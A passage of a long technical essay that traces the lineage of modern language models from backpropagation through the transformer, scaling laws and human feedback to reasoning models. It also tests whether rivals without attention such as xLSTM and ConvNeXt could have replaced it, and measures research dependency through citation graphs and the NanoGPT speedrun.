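|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut connections | Older networks, then very deep image networks | 2015 in its modern form | Part of it |
| Layer normalization | Image networks, then recurrent networks | 2016 | Part of it |
| Adam | General-purpose optimization | 2014 | Tool |
| Subword tokens | Data compression, then translation | 2015 | Tool |
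| Graphics chips (GPUs) | Computer graphics | Before 2014 | Tool (hardware) |

The four algorithmic ingredients all took their modern form between December 2014 and July 2016, after attention and before the transformer. None of them needed attention, and different teams developed them over the same period. This is direct evidence of width, since at least five strands of work, counting attention, were advancing at once.

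### From the transformer to reasoning models

The first transformers learned translation from sentence pairs, about 4.5 million for English and German. Most tasks have far fewer labelled examples. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI kept only the decoder half of the transformer and trained it to predict the next token in some 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it briefly on each of 12 language tasks, and it beat the previous best result on nine.

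The first GPT used a transformer, but pre-training didn't require one. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had pre-trained LSTMs on plain text in 2015. When Radford's team replaced GPT's transformer with an LSTM, the average score across their tasks fell by 5.6 points. The transformer worked much better, and its advantage mattered more as models grew.

As language models grew, developers had to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as model size, data and compute increase. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this rule, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, fewer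 than two per parameter.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget. This works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. One of their fits was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸,

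where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first term is the loss that no model can avoid. The second is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. For about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 1.94 before rounding, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests.

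Hoffmann's team blamed the earlier error on learning-rate schedules. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Later reanalyses attributed more of the error to how Kaplan's team had counted computation and tuned its small models. The correction required no new method under either explanation. Once the 2020 rule was published, any laboratory with enough chips could have found the error that year, so the 26 months between the two papers were mostly a delay in checking.

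A pre-trained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. The method used to close this gap was first developed for simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of a robot or game, and trained a separate network to predict their choices. If that network assigns two behaviours the rewards r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)), which is 88% when r₁ is greater by 2. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the behaviour to earn a higher predicted reward. The paper appeared on 12 June 2017, the same day as the transformer paper, and neither depended on the other. OpenAI later combined the two advances by applying the method to its language models. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that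 people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and people can't easily judge a long mathematical argument. Reasoning models replace much of this judgement with automatic checks, such as whether the final answer is right or the program passes its tests. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 but kept the method largely secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero writes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets an advantage of

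Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one attempt in four succeeds, the successful attempt gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a competition for strong American school students.

The formula also explains why this method depends heavily on pre-training. If all attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A network with random parameters would essentially never write a correct proof, so the starting model must already succeed sometimes. Training on human feedback was less essential. DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, although the web text used in pre-training probably included answers written by models that had been trained on human feedback.

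### Schmidhuber's competing genealogy

Schmidhuber traces the transformer to a different ancestor, the "fast weight programmer" he described in March 1991. In it, one network continually rewrites the parameters of another as the input arrives, and those parameters serve as a short-term memory. He published the idea in a journal as *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992).

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, worked out the connection. Without the softmax, attention adds up the values v, each multiplied by the match between its key k and the current query q:

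y = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = W q.

The sum in brackets is a matrix W that doesn't depend on the query. A network can therefore store only W and update it at each token with W ← W + v kᵀ, one of the update rules from 1991. Linear transformers, the models that use attention in this form, are fast weight programmers except for a normalizing step.

The equivalence doesn't extend to the 2017 transformer, because the softmax prevents the regrouping. The matrix W has a fixed size and can hold only as many separate associations as a key has numbers, so with keys of length 64, the 65th association must interfere with the others. A standard transformer stores every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. The 1991 version also had no separate query and passed the updated matrix through an activation function.

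Ha and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Munich 1991*, extend the claim to nearly every main component of modern AI. Besides fast weights, Schmidhuber counts an early form of distillation, Hochreiter's thesis, and a form of pre-training in which each of a stack of recurrent networks learned to predict its next input and passed on only what it had failed to predict. In *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter reply written with the help of AI, akmaier accepts much of the priority claim but credits the 2017 team with a combination of components and training methods that worked on real text and suited the available chips. akmaier also points to the decades of experiments and cheaper computing in between.

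The fast-weight papers came before the transformer, but nothing in the published record shows that the transformer needed them. Vaswani's team cited the LSTM but none of the fast-weight papers. Some influence is still possible, since other researchers had noted a link between fast weights and attention in 2016, according to Schlag and colleagues. If Schmidhuber is right about the mathematics, a close relative of self-attention existed six years before the LSTM and 23 years before Bahdanau's attention, so self-attention did not logically depend on either.

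Computing may have been too expensive in 1991 for anyone to turn that year's idea into a useful language model. Schmidhuber himself says it cost millions of times more then than now. With hardware a millionth as fast for the same money, the base transformer's 12-hour training run would have taken about 1,400 years.

### The lineage in 2026

The leading American companies no longer publish their architectures in detail, so the evidence comes mostly from Chinese models with open designs. These models still combine attention, or something close to it, with shortcut connections and normalization. They are trained first to predict the next token and then with reinforcement learning, which developers now apply to long tasks in which the model runs code and uses other tools, as well as to single questions.

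Other parts have changed. Many large models replace each small network in the transformer with a "mixture of experts", a set of networks, only a few of which process each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Shazeer and colleagues introduced the modern form of this layer in early 2017, inside LSTM models. Some models are also no longer trained with Adam. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in 2025 with a variant of Muon, an optimizer that treats each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers.

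Mainstream language models now also use ideas from the fast-weight line. Schlag's team had proposed a better update for the matrix memory W, which looks up the value v̄ already stored for a key k and adds only a fraction β of the difference between the new value v and the old one: W ← W + β(v − v̄)kᵀ. This corrects old entries instead of adding new ones on top of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses a gated version of this rule in three-quarters of its layers and softmax attention in the rest, and Qwen3.5 (February 2026) kept the approach. A related family of models, which includes Mamba, descends even more directly from older work. Irie and Gershman show that its core update is the LSTM's memory equation with gates that depend only on the input, which lets a chip compute all positions in parallel.

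### Counting the steps

The length of the chain from backpropagation to a reasoning model depends on what counts as a step.

| How the history is cut | Steps in the longest chain |
|---|---|
| Broad stages | 4 |
| Well-known advances, in the usual order | 11 |
| The same list without advances that a reasoning model can skip | 8 |
| Only advances that are part of the next one, in the systems as built | 5 |
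| Individual findings | 17 |

The strict chain of dependencies behind today's language models has four stages: gradient training, attention networks, pre-training and reinforcement learning. The usual list has 11 advances: backpropagation, the LSTM, the encoder–decoder, attention, attention without recurrence, the transformer, generative pre-training, scaling laws, the Chinchilla correction, human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning. The strict chain omits scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction because a developer who divides compute badly between model size and training data can still train a reasoning model by using more compute. It omits human feedback because R1-Zero learned to reason without it. Counting only links in which the later advance contains the earlier one leaves weighted-sum attention, self-attention without recurrence, the transformer, the pre-trained transformer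 and the reasoning model.

The 17-step version of the chain splits the LSTM into four steps: the use of backpropagation in recurrent networks, the diagnosis of the vanishing gradient, the memory cell and the forget gate. It adds the drop in quality on long sentences before attention, and self-attention inside an LSTM before self-attention without one. It also adds the problem with unscaled dot products before the transformer, and the decoder-only transformer after it. The last two additions, prompting a model without further training and getting it to write out its reasoning, come between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

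About 38 years separate the 1986 paper from o1, whether the history is divided into 4 steps or 17, and the steps are very unevenly spaced. The encoder–decoder came 17 years after the LSTM, but attention led to the transformer in 33 months, and the transformer led to generative pre-training in 12.

The side branches also limit how much time a shortcut on the main line could have saved. In the list of well-known advances, the path to the transformer through attention has six steps, counting both ends, and the path through the LSTM, highway networks and residual networks has five. If the transformer needed every ingredient in the table, researchers who skipped the LSTM-based encoder–decoder and went straight to self-attention in 2014 would still have had to wait for layer normalization, the last ingredient to appear, in July 2016. The transformer followed 11 months later.

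## Whether a missing predecessor could have been replaced

Today's leading language models contain attention, but equally good models might have been possible without it. To find out, researchers take an older or rival method that lacks attention, give it modern training and compare it with a transformer. The argument has three premises:

1. A transformer reaches a certain performance with a certain amount of data and training compute.
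2. A rival without attention reaches the same performance with similar data and compute.
3. Nothing else in the rival depended on attention.

If all three premises hold, there was another way to reach that performance, and attention was not strictly necessary for it. The same reasoning applies to any other component. Experiments can test the first two premises directly, but the third is a claim about history. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

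### The LSTM with modern training

Few people had tried an LSTM at the scale of a modern language model when Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, rebuilt it. An ordinary LSTM cell stores a single number. The main version of xLSTM stores a matrix:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ.

The value v and key k come from the current token, and later tokens read the memory with a query. This is the fast-weight memory of 1991 with an LSTM's forget and input gates. The gates depend only on the current input, so training can run in parallel.

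Pöppel and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. At the largest size, xLSTM scored 8.89, the recurrent model Mamba 9.14 and a Llama-type transformer 9.44. Transformers still did best on a test in which small models had to memorize up to 256 pairs of items and recall them on request.

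A year later, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTMs with transformers over 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, across almost five orders of magnitude. This seems to be because it uses less compute to relate tokens to one another, so the same budget can train a larger model, rather than because it has better memory. When each model had the best size for its budget, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had nearly the same loss.

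Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, is an author of both papers. Beck and colleagues also trained both architectures with a recipe developed for xLSTM, which may have lowered the transformers' performance. xLSTM keeps the keys, values and queries of attention, so it shows only that a model can do without the softmax and a record of every token, not that it can do without attention altogether.

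Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, stayed closer to the original LSTM. They computed its gates from the current token alone, leaving out the previous hidden state, and dropped the output gate and some activation functions. Each step then changes the cell state c to f·c + b, where f and b are known in advance for every token. Two such steps combine into one of the same form, with multiplier f₂f₁ and added term f₂b₁ + b₂. A chip can therefore use a parallel scan, merging neighbouring steps in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, until it has covered 4,096 tokens in 12 rounds. At that length, one training step of the minimal LSTM ran 1,361 times as fast as one of a standard LSTM written in the same software.

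Removing the hidden state from the gates makes a single layer weaker, but stacking layers makes up for much of this. On a task that requires copying some tokens and ignoring others, accuracy rose from 37.6% with one layer to 96.0% with three. In a small language-modelling test on Shakespeare, the minimal LSTM reached a loss of 1.555 and a transformer 1.547. Feng and colleagues could not test large models because they had only older chips with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their result shows that an LSTM can train in parallel, but gives little evidence of how it would compare with a transformer at scale.

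In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) have since trained LSTMs with 7 billion parameters that keep the previous hidden state in the gates. Their method starts with a guess for every hidden state in a text, approximates the network by a linear one around that guess, and uses a parallel scan to correct all the states together. Three rounds of correction were enough. To keep the computation manageable, they let each number in the memory depend on its own past values but not on its neighbours'. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2.

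The LSTM's lead over the transformer is less impressive than it looks. Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in a transformer's layout with their LSTM cells, but they also added convolutions and gated shortcuts from Mamba, which the transformer lacked. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all the models scored between 23% and 27%, about the same as guessing. Still, the experiment shows that a recurrent network without keys and queries can be competitive at this size.

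### Hybrids in current models

Mamba is a state-space model. The memory update in these models is linear, so a parallel scan can compute it. Linear attention, as in the fast-weight models, has the same property. But both kinds of model have a fixed-size memory, which limits recall. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that lists a long string of bits and then reads the one at position 36. A fixed-size memory can't hold a list of unlimited length, whereas attention can look up the bit at the right position.

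A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track the values of five variables through an unlimited number of swaps, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, but certain recurrent layers can. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can solve a task that neither kind of layer can solve alone, in which a program swaps the variables and then uses the value of one as a position in a list.

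Merrill and colleagues also ran one of the cleanest large comparisons so far. They started from Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters. Three-quarters of its layers use attention over only the last 4,096 tokens, and the rest use attention over the whole text. They replaced the short-range layers with Gated DeltaNet, the gated delta-rule layer that Qwen3-Next also uses, and otherwise changed little. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer, which are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. It scored lower on code after the first stage of training (17.1 against 19.6) but slightly higher after further training on selected data.

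The largest open models now include hybrids. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its paper *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model as the first open one with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), it scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine learning writer Raschka counts 69 linear-attention layers among its 93. The other 24 use a compressed form of softmax attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the 69 linear-attention layers and restricts the other 24 to at most 2,048 selected positions per query.

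Developers disagree about which linear layer to use. According to Raschka's *Hybrid Attention*, Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, Ling 2.5 uses Lightning Attention and Nemotron 3 uses Mamba-2. Some models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, stayed with softmax attention, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*. The type of linear layer may not matter much. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrids the linear layers help build the query and the softmax layers then do the lookup, and that these roles are similar with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

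Positional encodings have also become replaceable. A hybrid can do without them because its recurrent layers read the text in order. Kimi K3 has none. Merrill and colleagues removed them from their hybrid late in training, and it scored 85.0 on a test with 64,000 tokens of text. A version that kept and stretched them scored 76.9, and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. An ablation on a pure transformer would have made positional encodings look more fundamental than they are.

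### Image recognition

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them like words, overtook convolutional networks around 2020. The newer models also had newer training recipes, so it was unclear how much attention had contributed. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou retrained ResNet-50, the 50-layer residual network of 2015, without changing its architecture. With the usual recipe, it reaches about 76% accuracy on ImageNet. Their recipe used a newer optimizer, a different loss, heavy distortion and blending of the training images, and 600 passes through the images instead of about 90. Accuracy rose to 80.4%. They warned that training both models with the same recipe doesn't make a comparison fair, since ResNet-50 beat a small vision transformer under one recipe and lost to it under another.

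In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Zhuang Liu and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt by changing the architecture of ResNet-50 step by step towards the design of Swin, a vision transformer, without adding attention.

| Change, added to all those above it | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with standard training | 76.1 |
| Modern training recipe, 300 passes | 78.8 |
| More of the layers in the third stage | 79.4 |
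| Image cut into patches at the input | 79.5 |
| Filters that each see one channel, and wider layers | 80.5 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.6 |
| Larger filters | 80.6 |
| Fewer activation functions and normalization layers | 81.4 |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0 |

Swin's smallest version scored 81.3% with about the same computation per image as ConvNeXt. Changes to training account for 2.7 points of ConvNeXt's 5.9-point gain, and no other row in the table adds more than one point. Liu and colleagues stressed that other researchers had already tried each design change separately.

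MLP-Mixer has neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. Ilya Tolstikhin and colleagues (2021) arranged the image patches in a table, with one row per patch and one column per feature. One small network mixes the numbers in each column, which passes information between patches, and another mixes those in each row. The mixing weights are the same for every image, whereas attention computes new ones from the image's content. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, a Mixer scored 76.4% and a vision transformer 79.7%. More data largely made up for the missing attention, as the gap shrank to 1.2 points with 14 million training images and 0.6 points with 300 million, though the models also grew.

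In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on 4 billion labelled images. The best reached 90.4% on ImageNet, comparable to vision transformers with similar compute. MLP-Mixer never became a standard design. Vision transformers are the usual choice for the largest models, but ConvNeXt is still in use. For its 2025 release of the DINOv3 image models, Meta distilled a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters into several ConvNeXts for devices with little computing power.

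In *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022), Andrej Karpathy recreated a small convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained by backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original network had 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on 7,291 images on a workstation. Those images were not available, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop. He then added newer ideas one at a time.

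| Change, added to all those above it | Passes over the data | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt network of 1989 | 23 | 4.09 |
| Softmax output with the loss used today | 23 | 4.38 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | 23 | 3.59 |
| Random shifts of the images by one pixel | 60 | 2.19 |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function | 80 | 1.59 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Together the changes cut the error by about 60% without slowing down the finished network. With about seven times as many training images, the old network's error was 2.74% and the modernized network's was 1.25%. Karpathy also tried a vision transformer of similar size, but it did worse than the convolutional network.

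The largest improvement came from shifting the images, which needed no earlier discovery. LeCun's team could have done this in 1989, but training for 80 passes would have taken them about ten days instead of three. Scarce computing power may have held this step back.

### The hindsight objection

The main objection to all of these experiments concerns the third premise. Much of the rebuilt networks' design comes from the networks they compete with, so a researcher who had never seen a transformer might not have known what to build. The strongest evidence for this comes from Pöppel and colleagues, who turned a plain LSTM into xLSTM one change at a time, training each version on 15 billion tokens.

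| Version | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM with many layers | 608 | 2,417.86 |
| With shortcuts and layer normalization | 506 | 35.46 |
| With a transformer-style widening network in each block | 506 | 26.01 |
| With exponential gates | 427 | 17.70 |
| With matrix memory | 408 | 13.48 |

The plain LSTM barely learned, while a transformer of about the same size as the final version of the LSTM scored 14.25. Shortcuts and normalization, neither of which is specific to the LSTM, account for about four-fifths of the total improvement in loss. Most of the difference therefore came from parts other than attention, though comparing only the plain LSTM with a transformer would suggest that attention was indispensable.

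Neither shortcut connections nor layer normalization came from the transformer, so both would have been available even if nobody had invented attention. Similarly, researchers trained vision transformers with methods of blending and distorting images that had been developed on convolutional networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network trained with a recipe taken from vision transformers, so part of that recipe originally came from work on convolutional networks.

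The bias can also favor transformers, because thousands of people have spent years tuning them while their rivals have had far less attention from researchers. Gundlach and colleagues found that a plain LSTM falls further behind a transformer as compute grows, but they say that they found very little work on how to scale LSTMs and that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's results. They cite plain gradient descent as a warning. Researchers long considered it much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small gap with the right settings.

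The objection is hardest to answer for the choice of parts. Liu and colleagues had Swin as a guide and could keep whatever changes moved their network closer to it. In 2016, a team with the same list of possible changes would not have known which ones to combine or how good the result could be. Danieli and colleagues likewise started from a transformer's layout, used the Chinchilla rule to decide how much text each model needed, and knew that a 7-billion-parameter language model was worth training. So the experiments are good evidence that attention was not strictly necessary, but much weaker evidence that its absence would have caused little delay.

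### What was replaceable, and when

Softmax attention looks replaceable in image recognition and in about three-quarters of a language model's layers, but the strongest language models still use some of it. More broadly, in all of them the content of a token affects how the model stores or retrieves it. Fixed mixing weights were enough for MLP-Mixer on images, but they work badly on text. On the selective copying task, Feng and colleagues quote an accuracy of 18.3% for S4, a state-space model whose memory update is the same for every token. Accuracy was 97.0% when the update depended on the token.

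Normalization seems replaceable too. *Transformers without Normalization* (Jiachen Zhu et al., 2025) swapped it for a simple S-shaped function with a learned scale and got similar results in language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Shortcuts are harder to do without. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (Bobby He et al., 2023) trained transformers with neither shortcuts nor normalization by carefully controlling how signals pass through attention, but they took about five times as many training steps to match standard transformers. All of the successful networks here learned by backpropagation, and the language models all learned by predicting the next token, so the experiments provide no substitute for either.

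The same experiments can help show when a substitute for the transformer could have been built. Pöppel and colleagues also tested an xLSTM whose forget and input gates were constants. It reached a perplexity of 13.95, still better than the transformer's 14.25. Its main parts are a matrix memory (1991), a constant rate of forgetting for that memory (Jimmy Ba and colleagues, 2016), shortcuts (2015) and layer normalization (2016). All of these existed by the end of 2016, about half a year before the transformer, although some details of the block layout and training recipe came later. Training a model with 409 million parameters on 15 billion tokens takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only 1.6 times what Vaswani's team estimated for their larger transformer, so hardware was probably not the obstacle.

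It is unclear whether anyone would have taken this route. In November 2016 James Bradbury and colleagues published a recurrent network with gates that depended only on the input, and by 2018 Eric Martin and Chris Cundy had trained similar networks with a parallel scan. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their minimal version of the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, is nearly the same as Martin and Cundy's network. Yet recurrent language models with more than 10 billion parameters appeared only around 2023. The transformer's success may have drawn researchers away from this route. It may also have given them a reason to return, because attention requires so much computation on long texts.

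## Dependency graphs measured from research papers and from the NanoGPT speedrun

Machine learning has produced more than a million papers, too many to trace by hand, so several teams have used software to build graphs of papers and methods. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a much smaller record, with a measured gain for every step. Nobody designed either kind of data to measure serial depth, so any estimate of depth depends heavily on what the arrows in each graph mean.

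### Tracing lineages through citations

In 1989, Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian published main path analysis, an early method for finding lines of development, and tried it on papers about the discovery of DNA. The method treats every citation as an arrow from the older paper to the newer one. In a common version, the researcher lists all paths from the papers that cite nothing else in the collection to the papers that nothing else in it cites, and counts how many use each arrow. The main path follows the arrows with the highest counts.

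Suppose papers A and B lead to C, C leads to D, and D leads to E and F. All four paths through this graph use the arrow from C to D, so that arrow has a count of 4. Every other arrow is on two paths and has a count of 2, so the main path runs through C and D.

A high count means that many routes from older to newer papers run through that citation, but D may not have needed C, which could be a popular survey or a method with several good substitutes. The procedure also finds a main path in any network, even one with hundreds of independent branches, so a main path isn't evidence that a field advanced along a single chain.

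Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Atlas*, tried to identify which citations show that one work builds on another. They collected 1,030,314 AI papers from 1965 to 2025 and identified 8,155 methods, along with their alternative names. A language model then gave each citation one of seven labels based on how the paper discussed the cited work. The resulting graph has 9.4 million edges.

| Label | Meaning | Counts as lineage |
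|---|---|---|
| Extends | Adds a capability or component to the earlier method | Yes |
| Improves | Makes part of the method better without changing its core | Yes |
| Replaces | Swaps an essential part for a different mechanism | Yes |
| Adapts | Moves the method to a new field or task | Yes |
| Uses component | Borrows the method as a supporting part | No |
| Compares | Tests against the method | No |
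| Background | Mentions the method as context | No |

This division doesn't match strict dependency. A "replaces" edge would put recurrent networks in the transformer's lineage, even though the transformer works without them. Batch normalization would probably count as a component of the residual network and be left out of the lineage, although it helped make very deep networks trainable.

For every edge except background, the language model also had to quote a passage naming the limitation that the new method addressed. A program then deleted edges whose quotations didn't appear in the paper or whose predecessor had a later date than the new method. These passages could help identify cases where one method exposed the problem that another solved. But authors often write their motivation after they have a result, so a passage may not reflect how they found it.

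Yujun Wu's team checked the graph against 30 surveys, which contained 2,268 methods, 1,462 relations between them and 133 chains. Intern-Atlas included 91.0% of the methods and had a path, though not always a direct edge, for 89.7% of the relations. Individual labels were less reliable, at 70.4% accuracy. If errors were independent, all four labels in a chain of five methods would be right only about a quarter of the time (0.704⁴ ≈ 0.25). Some errors, such as confusing "extends" with "improves", matter little because they don't change the chain's length.

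The surveys contain some evidence about width. The 2,268 methods have only 1,462 relations between them. Each relation can join at most two separate pieces of a graph, so the methods must form at least 806 pieces, averaging fewer than three methods each. Either many methods developed separately, or survey writers leave out most of the connections.

The team doesn't report the lengths of the 133 chains. One chain it prints has five methods, from the image network VGG through ResNet, ResNeXt and ConvNeXt to ConvNeXt V2. Two simpler searches of the same graph each found a chain of seven methods for ConvNeXt V2, one starting with recurrent networks for speech recognition and the other with the LSTM's forget gate. The length of a model's chain therefore depends on which route the search takes through the graph.

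Intern-Atlas's own search favours long routes. It ranks chains by

rank = w₁ × (length / maximum length) + w₂ × average confidence + w₃ × average visits,

where the w's are fixed weights, confidence is the language model's certainty about each edge, and visits are the number of times the search passed through each step. Between two chains with equal confidence and visits, the longer one wins. This is sensible for writing a history, since a longer chain skips fewer stages. But serial depth depends on the quickest sufficient route. The search also stops each look-ahead after five steps, which works against very long chains. The lengths it returns therefore partly reflect its settings.

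The graph is more informative about branching. For example, it connects the transformer to the language models BERT and GPT, to vision transformers, and to DETR, which detects objects in images. Different teams could work on each of these once the transformer existed. Measuring serial depth would require another kind of label, for whether a later method could have used something else in place of the earlier one.

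### Graphs of comparisons and trees of ideas

In *LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an arrow means the later paper used the earlier paper's method as a baseline in its experiments. The graph connects 67,502 papers through 164,948 arrows. The arrows come from 121,048 papers at 17 leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2025.

Researchers often choose rivals as baselines. The MLP-Mixer paper compared Mixer with a vision transformer, but Mixer didn't need the vision transformer to work. A paper about a new architecture may also train its model with Adam without using Adam as a baseline. The graph can therefore include false dependencies and miss real ones.

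LINEAGE has 13,315 roots, which have no baseline in the graph, and 28,488 leaves, which no later paper in the graph uses as a baseline. These are poor counts of starting points and dead ends, because a root may be a 2018 paper whose baselines are older than the collection, and a leaf may be a 2025 paper that researchers haven't had time to use as a baseline. Papers that aren't roots have about three baselines each.

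Pangjing Wu and colleagues created some of the graph's 3,950 separate components by splitting larger ones, so the total is not a count of independent lines of research. Popular baselines had joined many papers into components too broad for testing literature search tools, which was the team's goal. The team split the unusually large components by removing bridges, which are single links that hold two parts together, and by using an algorithm that looks for tightly connected groups. Splitting a component can also create new roots and leaves.

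A long path in LINEAGE may show how often researchers replaced the baseline they were trying to beat, but not how many steps they had to do one after another. Several papers with the same baseline in the same year suggest parallel work, though the teams may all have been attempting the same step.

*Towards Automatic Evolution Tree Generation from Citation Graphs* (Zhao, Hu and Zhao, 2026) organizes papers cited in surveys into trees of concepts. Its method, EvoTree, allows each concept only one parent and rejects groupings in which a parent is much newer than its children. The transformer combined attention, shortcut connections and normalization, but a tree can show only one of them as its parent. These rules also ensure that the result branches and moves forward in time, so neither feature is evidence about how the field developed.

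### A contest that logs every step

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems because its steps are changes to one working program. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Jordan (2024) explains in *Modded-NanoGPT* that contestants can change almost anything except the text, but must repeat the run often enough to show that the result isn't luck.

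The NanoGPT speedrun's baseline, set in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By April 2026 the log had 82 records, including the baseline, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Wang (2026) reported in June that Recursive SI, a group using AI for AI research, had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. The new record is about 35 times as fast as the baseline.

The log looks like a single chain of 82 steps because each contestant starts from the previous record's code, and it would look this way even if the changes were independent of each other. The contents of the changes are better evidence of which ones needed their predecessors.

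| Record | Change | Minutes | Needed an earlier record? | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | No | Kept, with a new core calculation |
| 5 | Four small changes, including normalized queries and keys | 22.3 → 15.2 | No | Mostly still in use in 2025 |
| 6 | Muon's extra work shared among the chips | 15.2 → 13.1 | Yes, record 3 | Reworked in 2025 |
| 11 | Shortcuts from early layers to late ones, higher learning rate | 7.8 → 7.2 | No | Fixed shortcuts became adjustable |
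| 12 | FlexAttention, software for custom attention patterns | 7.2 → 5.03 | No, but needed new software | Replaced by Flash Attention 3 |
| 13 | Attention window that grows during training | 5.03 → 4.66 | Only some form of windowed attention | Extended |
| 15 | Value embeddings arranged like the shortcuts of record 11 | 4.41 → 3.95 | Yes, records 11 and 14 | Simplified in record 17 |

Muon shows how a change can be new to the contest without needing any of its earlier records. An ordinary update may be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon evens out these strengths by repeatedly replacing each strength s with

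3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

A strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan credits a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse with suggesting this kind of calculation, which is a version of a method from 1933. The usual exact method would have been too slow. Jordan had worked out many of the details in a separate image-recognition contest.

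Muon also works outside the speedrun. According to METR, developers have since used it in much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

Record 12 could not have come much earlier, because it used FlexAttention, which came out in August 2024, only three months before. Record 13 used the attention windows that FlexAttention handled efficiently. But contestants later switched to Flash Attention 3 and kept the changing windows, so the windows could work without FlexAttention.

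Value embeddings are extra vectors for each token that the network mixes into its attention values. Contestants introduced them in record 14 and refined them in records 15, 16 and 17. The four records came within 13 days and, together with some unrelated code changes, cut the record time by 23%. A chain of real dependencies can therefore be completed quickly when each experiment lasts a few minutes.

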